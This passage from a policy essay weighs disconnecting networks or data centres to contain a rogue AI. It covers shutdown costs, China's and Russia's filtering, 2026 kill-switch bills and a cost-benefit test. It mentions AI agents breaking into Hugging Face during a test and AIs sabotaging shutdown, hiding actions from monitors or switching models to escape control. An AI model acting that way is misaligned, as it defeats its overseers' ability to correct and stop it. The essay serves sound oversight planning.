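People also adapt, which has the opposite effect. Over several months, shops could return to paper orders and courier companies could carry disks. Daily losses might then level off or fall, though living standards would still be lower than before the shutdown. None of the four methods includes either effect, and no country has been completely offline for long enough to show which would be larger.

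### Deaths

Deaths from lost connections are harder to count than financial losses, but some have clear links to an outage. In September 2025 a faulty upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls over more than half a day. Ordinary calls still worked, so the company was slow to notice. Authorities have linked the failure to at least two deaths.

The best statistical evidence comes from ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers until the hospital pays. Researchers at the University of Minnesota compared American hospitals before and during attacks. Among older patients already in hospital when an attack began, about four in 100 died there, compared with three in 100 normally. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients. A study of the 2017 WannaCry attack on English hospitals found no rise in deaths, although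 it could have missed a small one.

If about 200,000 older patients are in American hospitals on a given day, one extra death per 100 would mean 2,000 more deaths. This estimate could be too high for a shutdown, because ransomware also disables computers inside the hospital. It could also be too low, because hospitals under attack can send patients to unaffected hospitals nearby, and because it leaves out everyone who falls ill later. American regulators value a life saved at roughly $13 million, so 2,000 deaths would add about $26 billion to the four methods' estimates, which exclude deaths.

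In Iran, the shutdowns coincided with a war and a violent crackdown. Any deaths from lost connections are impossible to separate from the rest.

### Would slowing the internet cost less?

A government might avoid much of this cost by limiting speeds instead of cutting connections. Deloitte estimates that halving broadband speeds costs 0.15 per cent of daily output, compared with 1.9 per cent in its example of a full shutdown.

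Halving speeds would barely hinder an AI, since it would only double the minutes needed to copy the weights over a fast link. A limit of 1 megabit per second would delay the copying for months, but it is only enough for about three internet phone calls at once. Deloitte says a company with 50 employees could need 38 to 64 megabits per second, so applying this limit to everyone would stop many businesses almost as completely as a shutdown. Limiting only large transfers out of data centres would affect far fewer people, but it would disrupt cloud backups and video, and Deloitte's averages are too coarse to estimate the cost.

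## What would a permanently divided internet cost?

A permanent division costs less per day than a temporary shutdown, but the losses continue year after year. By West's formula, a 60-day shutdown of the United States would cost about nine days of output. A permanent division would cost the same amount in about two and a half years if it lowered output by 1 per cent, or in 200 days if it lowered output by 4.5 per cent. The main estimates for restricted data flows are close to these two percentages.

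### Technical, governmental and commercial division

*Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016) describes 28 ways in which the internet is dividing or could divide, grouped into technical, governmental and commercial fragmentation. Technical fragmentation occurs when something in the infrastructure keeps systems from fully exchanging data. For example, a rival set of DNS root servers could make the same web address lead to different places in different countries. Governmental fragmentation comes from policies that limit what people may do online, such as blocking a website or requiring companies to keep health records within the country. Commercial fragmentation comes from business practices, and OpenAI's 2024 decision to stop developers in China from using its models would be an example.

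Drake and colleagues call the technical cases fragmentation "of" the internet, and most of the others fragmentation "on" it. A law against exporting personal data, for example, leaves the cables working, and anyone willing to break the law can use them. Such a law can slow developers who obey it but barely hinders a rogue AI, whereas a technical division would obstruct both.

Fragmentation is also a matter of degree, as Drake (2017) cautions. Even a company's firewall counts as technical fragmentation, and hardly anyone wants to remove firewalls.

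### What the trade models find

The most detailed estimate is in *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Trade Organization (WTO). It models the world economy as countries and industries that buy from one another, and calculates how output and trade change when a cost changes.

In this model economy, limits on data flows raise the cost of exporting, and rules that require local storage raise firms' cost of managing data. Privacy safeguards increase customers' trust, so they buy more.

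The researchers estimated the first effect by using past trade to measure how exports respond to a country's score on an index of digital trade barriers. Replacing open rules with case-by-case permission adds 0.04 points to that score. This raises the cost of exporting by 23 per cent for "other business services" but by only 1.6 per cent for computer equipment. The estimates of trust and storage costs rely on a questionnaire sent to businesses.

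| Scenario | World output | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| Every country requires case-by-case permission for data to leave | −4.53% | −8.45% |
| Western and Eastern blocs require it only for data going to each other | −0.94% | −1.76% |
| Every country keeps all data at home | −4.63% | −8.49% |
| Every country keeps financial, telecoms and IT-services data at home | −0.56% | −0.95% |
| Every country drops its rules on data flows | −0.91% | −2.12% |
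| Every country allows data flows with safeguards | +1.77% | +3.60% |

World output is about $117 trillion a year, so restrictions between blocs would cost about $1.1 trillion a year and restrictions everywhere about $5.3 trillion. Restrictions between blocs would cost much less because countries trade a lot within their own bloc, many countries belong to neither bloc, and existing rules have already caused some of the losses.

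Even in the study's first scenario, "data flows doomsday", the networks still work and a firm can apply for permission to transfer data. None of the scenarios cuts off all traffic between blocs. A complete cutoff would presumably cost more, since it would also stop the transfers that officials would have approved.

The survey data behind the estimates are also limited. Businesses in 32 economies answered the questionnaire, but 25 answers came from Japan and only nine from the United States, and three-quarters of all answers came from larger firms. About 30 per cent of firms did not know what local storage would cost them. The study's regional losses in the doomsday scenario, about 6 to 11 per cent, also cannot average to its total of 4.53 per cent. The OECD/WTO researchers present the figures as a guide to relative size, and the figures are more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting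 a loss.

Losses are larger in models that add tariffs and other barriers between blocs, at 5 or 7 per cent in two cases that the study cites. Actual decoupling has been milder so far. In *Playing with Blocs*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2025) inferred trade costs from data for 2015 to 2023. Costs rose between the American and Chinese blocs but fell within each, and the average fell slightly. In their model, these changes raised real income in the median country by 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. This suggests that closer trade inside a bloc can make up for some of the loss from division. It doesn't show that division itself raises income, because countries might have lowered costs within a bloc without raising them elsewhere.

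Some countries might gain from a split. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model* (Serfaty and Stumpner, 2026) finds that world welfare falls but neutral countries typically gain, which gives bloc members a reason to leave. *AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) concludes that fragmentation slows the spread of AI between countries, though countries that keep links to several technology hubs could be better off than they would be without fragmentation.

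The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which countries outside the blocs suffer more than average. It puts the current cost of fragmented trade and finance at $213 billion to $307 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of world output. If neutral countries do gain from connecting the blocs, they will want to keep their links to both, and a rogue AI could use those links to move from one bloc to the other.

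### What the models leave out

The models mostly treat data as an input to trade, so they leave out much of its value to research. Google's withdrawal of its search engine from mainland China in 2010 gives some idea of the loss. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, compared economists there with economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan before and after the withdrawal. The mainland economists' published output fell by about 28 per cent relative to the others, and citations to their work fell by 30 per cent. The falls were smaller for those with foreign co-authors, at about 20 per cent for output and 22 per cent for citations. Output among the most-cited quarter fell by 39.5 per cent.

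These are large effects for the loss of one search engine, and other changes on the mainland around 2010 might explain part of them. But the larger losses among top researchers are a bad sign for any field that depends on a few of them. China's blocking of Google's services in 2014 also affected Chinese inventors, whose patents then drew on a narrower range of technology, especially in fields close to science.

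The OECD/WTO model also leaves out duplicated infrastructure. It estimates that keeping all data at home costs only 0.1 percentage points more than requiring permission everywhere, or about $117 billion a year. That difference covers local data management but not separate cables, operating systems, app stores and AI models for each bloc. The model also omits economies of scale and network effects. Including them could raise the estimated cost of division, but it could also make protecting domestic companies look more worthwhile.

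A divided internet would also weaken security, a cost that trade figures do not capture. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used by programs worldwide, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the tool. They released a fix the next month. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. On a divided internet, a report like this might arrive later or reach only one side.

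Researchers who watch for attacks also need equipment on both sides. *Split Skies* (2026) describes extending a "network telescope" into the Asia-Pacific region and mainland China. A network telescope records unsolicited traffic, such as attackers' scans for weak machines. Local business practices and strict sign-up rules made the extension difficult, but the new nodes recorded heavy scanning that the Western ones had not.

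### China's filtered network

China's network is connected to the rest of the world, but the state filters the traffic between them. Most international traffic goes through a few gateways run by state-owned carriers. The filter, known abroad as the Great Firewall, returns false answers to some DNS lookups, drops traffic to blocked addresses, and cuts connections when it detects the name of a banned site. Most people in China cannot open Google, YouTube or Facebook, and since 2023 they have also had trouble reaching Hugging Face.

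Much other traffic still crosses the border. Companies can lease approved international lines, banks and exporters exchange data with foreign partners, and programmers can usually reach GitHub. Some people use VPNs. Hussinger and Palladini cite a 2015 survey at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in which 26 per cent of respondents said they could regularly get past the filter, though none of the common methods worked well.

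Economists disagree about whether the firewall has made China poorer. Sun (2026), in *Blocking the Giants*, models mobile apps and estimates that removing the firewall would lower Chinese welfare by 0.146 per cent and raise American welfare by 0.311 per cent. Chinese users would gain from better apps, but companies such as Tencent would lose more than that in profits to foreign rivals such as Meta. An earlier abstract of *Blocking the Giants* instead found that the firewall's harm to Chinese users outweighed the extra income. Because the estimate for China changed sign between versions, it is weak evidence either way. Neither version covers research or politics.

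Foreign companies lost business. According to 2020 testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Google missed out on $32.5 billion in search revenue between 2013 and 2019. Chinese competitors presumably earned some of that money instead, so the world as a whole lost less than that.

A complete break would probably cost more. Rhodium Group (2016) forecast that driving out foreign technology firms would cost China at least 1.77 per cent of its output, then about $200 billion a year. China has not gone that far, so the forecast is untested.

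### Russia's sovereign internet

Russia added its controls to a network that had been fairly open, with hundreds of providers and many links abroad. Its sovereign-internet law, which took effect in November 2019, requires providers to install state-supplied equipment that inspects and blocks traffic. It also allows the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, to take control of routing in an emergency, and provides for a national version of DNS and regular exercises.

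The government called the first exercise, in December 2019, a success and said ordinary users had noticed nothing. Outsiders could not check what it had disconnected. During a regional test in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services for about a day, and many VPNs failed too.

In 2025 Russia began cutting off mobile data across whole regions. Officials said this would stop Ukrainian drones from navigating over the phone network. To reduce the disruption, the digital ministry drew up an allowlist of services that would keep working on phones during the cuts. The first version, in September 2025, included government services, large Russian shopping sites, the search company Yandex, the social network VK and a state-backed messenger called Max. For a phone user during a cut, this comes close to a technical division of the internet, although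 home and office lines usually keep wider access.

Data still crosses Russia's border the rest of the time. Many foreign websites still load, companies exchange data with partners in China and elsewhere, and people keep finding VPNs that work.

The equipment costs far less than the disruption. Forbes Russia reported in 2024 that Roskomnadzor planned to spend 59 billion roubles, about $650 million, on upgrading its filters by 2030. Top10VPN estimated that Russia's restrictions cost $11.9 billion in 2025 alone, about half a per cent of the country's yearly output, though the estimate has the weaknesses of the calculator used to produce it.

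Russia has also had trouble with software updates. In March 2022 the developer of a widely used free software component added code that erased files on computers with Russian or Belarusian IP addresses. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, advised people to temporarily stop updating software. Doing so protected them from sabotage but delayed security fixes.

### Did either country's AI development slow down?

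Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier behind the firewall, which suggests that filtering a country's internet is not enough to stop advanced AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025) reports that they kept making progress even under American chip restrictions.

But China's firewall blocks little of what AI developers need most. Chinese engineers can read foreign papers, download free software and rent chips abroad. They can get open weights from domestic sites even when they can't reach Hugging Face. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek gained some of its capability from ordinary text sent across the border.

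*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the two countries' AI patents are becoming more alike in number and technical direction. Chinese patents still build heavily on American frontier technology, while American patents depend much less on Chinese work. This suggests China would have more to lose from a division that also blocked papers and code.

The firewall may even have helped Chinese AI by protecting the home market of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which later spent some of their profits on AI. In other industries, however, Han, Jiang and Mei find that Chinese firms in sectors more decoupled from the United States file more patents but become less productive, less profitable and less valuable. Nobody knows how fast Chinese AI would have advanced on an open internet, so we cannot rule out from China's record that the firewall slowed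 it moderately.

Russia is a worse test. Yandex and Sberbank train their own models, which lag behind the American and Chinese leaders. But sanctions have made chips hard to buy, and about 100,000 IT workers left in 2022, according to the digital minister. Either could explain the lag even if the sovereign-internet law had no effect. Russian developers can also still build on foreign work. The online bank T-Bank, for example, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

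To slow AI developers, a divided internet would have to block not only consumer websites but also papers, software and model weights. Travellers could still carry these files on a disk, and blocking them online would also stop most scientific exchange.

### The benefits claimed for division

Supporters argue that separate networks are less likely to fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. China and Russia largely escaped because few organisations there used the product. But countries can get that protection by using different software, without restricting any traffic.

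National filters also create new ways for many sites to fail at once. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor tried to slow Twitter by targeting its short web address, t.co, but also slowed other sites whose addresses contained that string, including microsoft.com. On 20 August 2025 the Great Firewall disrupted nearly all encrypted web traffic between China and the rest of the world for 74 minutes, and nobody has publicly explained why.

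The argument for local control is stronger. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards from Russian banks kept working inside the country because a national system had handled domestic payments since 2015. The American backbone companies Cogent and Lumen also stopped serving Russian customers that month, and traffic moved to other carriers. A country that expects sanctions has good reason to want domestic backups, but it can build them while staying connected. Russia ran its national payment system for seven years while Visa and Mastercard still operated there.

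Governments can also use local control to censor their critics, with the same equipment that keeps services running in a crisis. None of the output figures include that harm.

Some supporters want national rules to protect privacy. The OECD/WTO results partly support this, because removing all rules on data flows reduces trust and so lowers world output by 0.91 per cent. But the study's best result comes from open flows with safeguards, so the gain from trust is not a reason to close borders to data.

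The main benefit of a permanently divided internet for containing a rogue AI would be preparation. A government that already has filters, trained staff and an allowlist could close its network border sooner than one that had to improvise. But a government could instead keep that equipment in reserve and avoid most of the cost of permanent restrictions.

### Dividing the internet or isolating AI data centres

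Isolating only AI data centres should cost much less, though how much less depends on whether customers can still use the models. If developers spend $200 billion a year on computing for training and internal research, and isolation wastes a fifth of it, the loss would be $40 billion a year, or 0.03 per cent of world output. Both inputs are assumptions, although a fifth is in line with the computing power that OpenAI's monitoring needs. On the OECD/WTO estimate, restrictions between blocs would cost about 27 times that amount, and restrictions everywhere more than 130 times. Isolation would cost as much as dividing the world into blocs only if the waste were several times the whole computing budget for training and internal research.

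Cutting off customers as well would be far more expensive. If AI services were worth $500 billion a year to the people and firms that use them, losing them all would cost about 0.4 per cent of world output, a little under half the estimate for blocs. That value could grow quickly, and if AI services came to add 5 per cent to world output, cutting them off would cost more than the doomsday scenario for data flows.

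A regulator would also have to separate AI from the other services that share its data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft often host ordinary websites, online shops and company records in the same buildings as their accelerators. Disconnecting a whole site would take those services offline too, so the low estimate holds only if operators can isolate the accelerators and keep everything else connected.

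## Who could order a disconnection, and when would it be justified?

Someone must have the legal authority to order a disconnection, even one that isolates only the accelerators. Officials with power over a model can make its developer slow it down or switch it off, while those with power over a network can stop traffic between computers, whoever owns them and whatever they are running. A developer cannot switch off a rogue AI that runs on someone else's chips, so officials may need power over a network, or over the building that houses the chips, to contain it. Nearly all the American proposals of 2026 would give officials power over models only.

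### The proposals of 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would give the federal government the most detailed powers. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in training compute and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Companies would have to keep the ability to refuse new requests, block users, reduce a system's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the system down completely.

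The secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after certain incidents, such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company could appeal, first to the secretary and then to a federal court, but the order would stay in force during the appeal to the secretary. Defying it could cost the company $20 million a day, about 15 times what the smallest covered system earns in a day.

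The company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would get no access to its servers. The order would therefore affect only systems the company controls. It could end every customer's access to a model within minutes, but it could not stop someone from running a stolen copy.

The bill also has two gaps. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, during which a rogue population that doubled every day would grow about 33,000-fold. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also reports that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system that the company offers to others. The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and one of the models was unreleased.

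Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

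The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidelines on how organisations can find the AI agents on their networks, verify who built them and monitor what they do. It would not give anyone the power to shut anything down, but the guidelines could still help with a disconnection, since an organisation that knows which machines run agents can isolate only those machines.

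The FRONTIER Act is mainly about overseeing AI developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would require audits and assessments of developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

California Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September told two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including a way to require kill switches, but it did not create a shutdown power either. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that in 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required kill switches.

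The resulting recommendations go further than the order and would let state officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift it once the danger has passed, and investigate afterwards. Developers could ask a court to suspend the measure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to act. The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, in which a population that doubles daily would grow only fourfold.

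| Proposal | Who decides | What they could stop | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A large commercial model | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Its own model | Blocked in the Senate in September; House bill introduced |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody; NIST writes guidelines | Nothing directly | Introduced in September |
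| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A company's AI development | Introduced in July |
| California's recommendations | State officials | A model | Need legislation |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members take their seats in January. Its prospects after that are uncertain. The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes, and President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports support for kill switches in both parties but does not predict which laws will pass, or when. California's legislature could move sooner,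 since its members can propose new bills from 7 December.

### Older powers over networks

None of these proposals would let an official cut a network, so an American president would have to rely on older law to do so. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress added this power in January 1942, with telephones and telegraphs in mind. The act defines wire communication broadly enough that it may include the internet, but no court has settled the question. It is also unclear whether a rogue AI that no country controls would count as a threat of war.

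The threshold for radio is lower. The president can close radio stations, and remove equipment that emits radio waves, in any proclaimed national emergency or "public peril". Mobile phones and satellite terminals use radio, so the president may have clearer authority over wireless links than over the cables that carry most data between data centres.

The government also has a procedure, called Standard Operating Procedure 303, for shutting down mobile service in a limited area. Officials adopted it in 2006, after the 2005 London bombings, partly to stop people from setting off bombs by phone. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Homeland Security keep most of it secret.

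British ministers have broader powers on paper. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or service if this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. The power applies to providers, so a national disconnection would need directions covering every large one. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can also make temporary emergency regulations, which Parliament has to approve within seven days. These lapse after 30 days, so ministers would have to make new ones to cover a 60-day search for copies of an AI.

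Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would also let ministers give directions to large data centres when national security requires it. That power would be more useful against an AI running in a known data centre, because ministers could act without disconnecting everyone else.

International telecoms law would do little to prevent a disconnection. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, lets a member state suspend its international service if it immediately notifies the others. Human-rights law is stricter. The United States and Britain have both ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows limits on expression only if they have a basis in law and are necessary for an aim such as national security. The UN Human Rights Office concluded in 2022 that internet shutdowns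 very rarely pass this test. In 2020, India's Supreme Court ruled that Indian authorities may not suspend the internet indefinitely and must publish their orders. The same year, a West African regional court ruled that Togo had acted unlawfully when it cut access during protests in 2017.

A shutdown aimed at a rogue AI would be easier to justify legally than those, because it would not target anyone's speech. Under the covenant, governments may also suspend some of their duties, including this one, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. A government would therefore have to explain why stopping one model or isolating a few data centres was not enough. It would also have to keep the shutdown short and review it often.

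### Would a switch do more harm than good?

Some critics consider even the power over models a mistake. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly against future incidents. He also warns that companies may treat the legal minimum as all the safety they need, and that officials are more likely to use the power wrongly than well.

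He has a good case on speed. Homeland Security would depend on reports from the companies, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI took 54 days to understand what its agents were doing. His worry about a false baseline is harder to judge. Companies might well do the minimum, but no federal law required a switch before the incidents of 2026, and competition on safety did not prevent those incidents. Even if a company fails to notice a problem, a government order might still help once somebody does.

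In the Senate, Paul objected on grounds of scope, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Lieu's bill largely avoids the problem Paul raised by using two financial tests, but these also exclude a small company with a dangerous model.

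Another critic, Nguyen, argues in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down the whole internet is the only guaranteed kill switch, because a harness can switch models. Vermeer's analysis gives reason to doubt that even a full shutdown is guaranteed to work. But a measure can be useful without being certain to work. An agent that has to change models loses time and may end up with a weaker one, and several developers could block it at once if they shared what they knew about it.

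A disconnection would also hurt customers. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that firms could lose important processes overnight if officials used the power too aggressively or without clear standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* likewise criticises the outline of another House bill, the SAFE AI Act, for using phrases like "serious and immediate danger", which depend on judgement and cannot be measured. The AI Kill Switch Act is more exact in places, such as its criterion of ten deaths, but deaths are late evidence. The earlier signs it lists, such as a model hiding what it can do, take much more interpretation.

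### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher tries to settle some of these judgements in advance. His framework covers incidents in which people could regain control, but only at an extremely high cost. (Where regaining control would be impossible, he thinks the only useful work is prevention.) It divides the incidents by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental one, no AI intends this, but the systems together have become too fast or too entangled for people to manage. He then assigns measures to three classes of severity:

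| Class | Adversarial: escalate step by step | Accidental: trip a circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, sending other AI against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the AI compute, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on compute |
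| 2 | Shutting down power and industry, even at catastrophic cost, to prevent something worse | Shutdowns across many countries, disconnecting infrastructure at borders |

A circuit breaker is a rule that people set beforehand and a machine carries out. American stock exchanges, for example, normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers suit accidents because an accident stops once the systems can no longer affect one another, and people can then quickly switch everything back on. But an adversary would adapt, and if it knew what volume of traffic triggered a cut, it could stay just below it. He therefore wants people with the proper authority to decide each step taken against an adversary.

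Disconnecting a network therefore belongs to the middle class for both kinds of incident, above isolating single systems and below cutting a country's power. After an accident, the disconnection might last only an hour, because engineers may only need to disable whatever let the agents coordinate. After an adversarial incident, it might last months, because they have to find and remove the AI before reconnecting.

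The framework leaves out detection and verification, which responders need to tell an accident from an attack. The RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues describe suggest how hard that would be. Participants had to recommend a response to the president, and their recommendations varied widely depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Some of these responses ruled out others. For example, a government that blamed China might retaliate, while one that blamed a rogue AI would want Chinese officials to help disconnect infected machines.

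Many participants thought that current capabilities would be insufficient. Some feared that if a rogue AI really was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so widely in the scenario. Participants gave priority to ways to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Four role-plays of one scenario cannot show what a real government would do, and they started too late to test early containment. But the disagreement about who was responsible suggests that an order to disconnect might not come quickly.

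### A break-even test

Suppose officials have the authority and a rough idea of what they are facing. Disconnection is worth its cost if

p × q × L > C,

where p is the chance that the threat is real, q is how far disconnection lowers the chance of catastrophe if it is, L is the loss that the catastrophe would cause, and C is the cost of disconnecting. People pay C even if the alarm turns out to be false.

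Take an American government that is thinking about a 60-day national shutdown. It believes the threat has a 10 per cent chance of being real. If it is real, the shutdown would lower the chance of catastrophe from 60 to 40 per cent, so q is 0.2. The catastrophe would kill a million people, and at the $13 million per life that American regulators use, L is $13 trillion. The shutdown costs $200 billion, which lies between the $48 billion and nearly $800 billion that two of the standard methods give. Then

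0.1 × 0.2 × $13 trillion = $260 billion,

and the shutdown is just worth it. All four inputs are assumptions, so it helps to change them one at a time:

| Input | Pessimistic value | Benefit minus cost | Optimistic value | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance the threat is real | 1% | −$174 billion | 50% | +$1.1 trillion |
| q, fall in the chance of catastrophe | 0.01 | −$187 billion | 0.5 | +$450 billion |
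| L, loss avoided | 10,000 deaths | −$197 billion | 100 million deaths | +$25.8 trillion |
| C, cost | $800 billion | −$540 billion | $48 billion | +$212 billion |

"Optimistic" here means favourable to disconnecting. Changing any input can reverse the answer, but L has by far the largest effect. With 100 million deaths at stake, a shutdown would be worth it even if the threat had a 1-in-1,300 chance of being real. A government that followed this rule could shut the country down for two months on almost any alarm. If it acted on 1,300 alarms, it would spend $260 trillion, more than two years of world output, to respond to a single real threat.

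For that reason I would not let a large L settle the matter. A better reason for caution is that q, unlike the other inputs, can be negative. A capable AI might keep its numerical addresses and private links while the people hunting it lost email and software updates. The shutdown would then make the catastrophe more likely, and a larger L would make the mistake worse. When the stakes are very high, the decision depends on whether disconnection helps people more than it helps the AI, and there is less evidence about that than about any other input.

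Officials also have to compare disconnection with cheaper measures, not only with doing nothing. Suppose that stopping one model and isolating its data centres would cost $1 billion and lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. A national shutdown would add 5 more points, worth

0.1 × 0.05 × $13 trillion = $65 billion,

for an extra $199 billion. It no longer passes the test, even though it did when the only alternative was doing nothing.

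### How early should people act?

Rearranging the test shows how much evidence a measure needs. The measure is justified when p is greater than C ÷ (q × L).

If the AI is still inside one data centre, officials can isolate just that site, which might cost $1 billion and lower the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. With L at $13 trillion, that is worth doing if the threat has better than a 1-in-7,800 chance of being real. Once copies have spread, the $200 billion national shutdown, which lowers the risk by 20 points (q = 0.2), is justified only if that chance is at least 7.7 per cent. If officials wait until the shutdown can lower the risk by only 5 points, the� threshold rises to 31 per cent. Waiting gives them better evidence, but it also raises the probability needed to justify a shutdown.

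This favours a low standard of proof for small, reversible measures and a high one for a national shutdown. Officials still should not act on every faint sign, because people learn to ignore alarms that are often false, and customers may move to developers in countries without such rules. A hostile state could also fake the signs of a rogue AI to trick its rival into cutting its own network. At a cost of $200 billion, that would be among the most damaging cyberattacks ever.

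Waiting makes sense when the AI cannot spread much in the next few hours and those hours would probably show whether the alarm is false. If the AI population doubles every hour, there is no time to wait, but if it has to earn money for each new cluster, there might be days.

Another option is a short disconnection that ends automatically. Firms can cope with a day offline much better than with two months, so the first day costs comparatively little. Investigators could use it to check whether the threat is real before anyone decides on a longer shutdown. The risk is that connections resume before they finish, while copies of the AI are still running, although the AI would have lost a day of growth.

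### Other ways to stop an AI

The quickest of several alternatives to cutting a network is to stop one model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can halt their own systems. Under Lieu's bill, officials could make a developer move customers to an earlier version or a backup system, which would limit the disruption.

Cutting the power to a data centre stops every model in it. Vermeer told USA Today that a kill switch for a single building could be "trivially easy", and might mean pulling a plug. Large data centres also have batteries and generators, so someone has to shut those down as well as cutting the outside supply. Investigators would lose whatever was in the chips' memory, and other tenants would go offline. A sudden drop in demand also strains the grid. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power within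 moments of each other. That removed 1,500 megawatts of demand, and grid operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the voltage down.

Officials could track the location of chips to find out which buildings to cut off. In one design, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the location down to a country or region. The method needs a network connection, so it cannot locate chips behind an air gap, and a national shutdown would disable it when investigators wanted to use it. It also cannot show what a chip is running.

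The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, proposed a much broader measure in a draft treaty of November 2025. Member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³, would need monitoring, while DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, would break the ban. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16, running at 40 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed, would take about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the rule works well against secret training. It is less useful against a rogue AI that already exists, because two ordinary servers with 16 H100s between them can run a trillion-weight model and would be exempt.

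| Measure | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping one model | Minutes, if the developer acts | Copies that the developer controls | Customers lose the service or get an older model |
| Cutting power to named data centres | Minutes to hours, with staff on site | Everything running in those buildings | Other tenants go offline, evidence in memory disappears |
| Tracking chips | Years to introduce, then seconds per check | Connected chips that support it | Owners reveal where their hardware is |
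| MIRI's training caps | Probably years of negotiation | Large training runs in member countries | Frontier development stops there |
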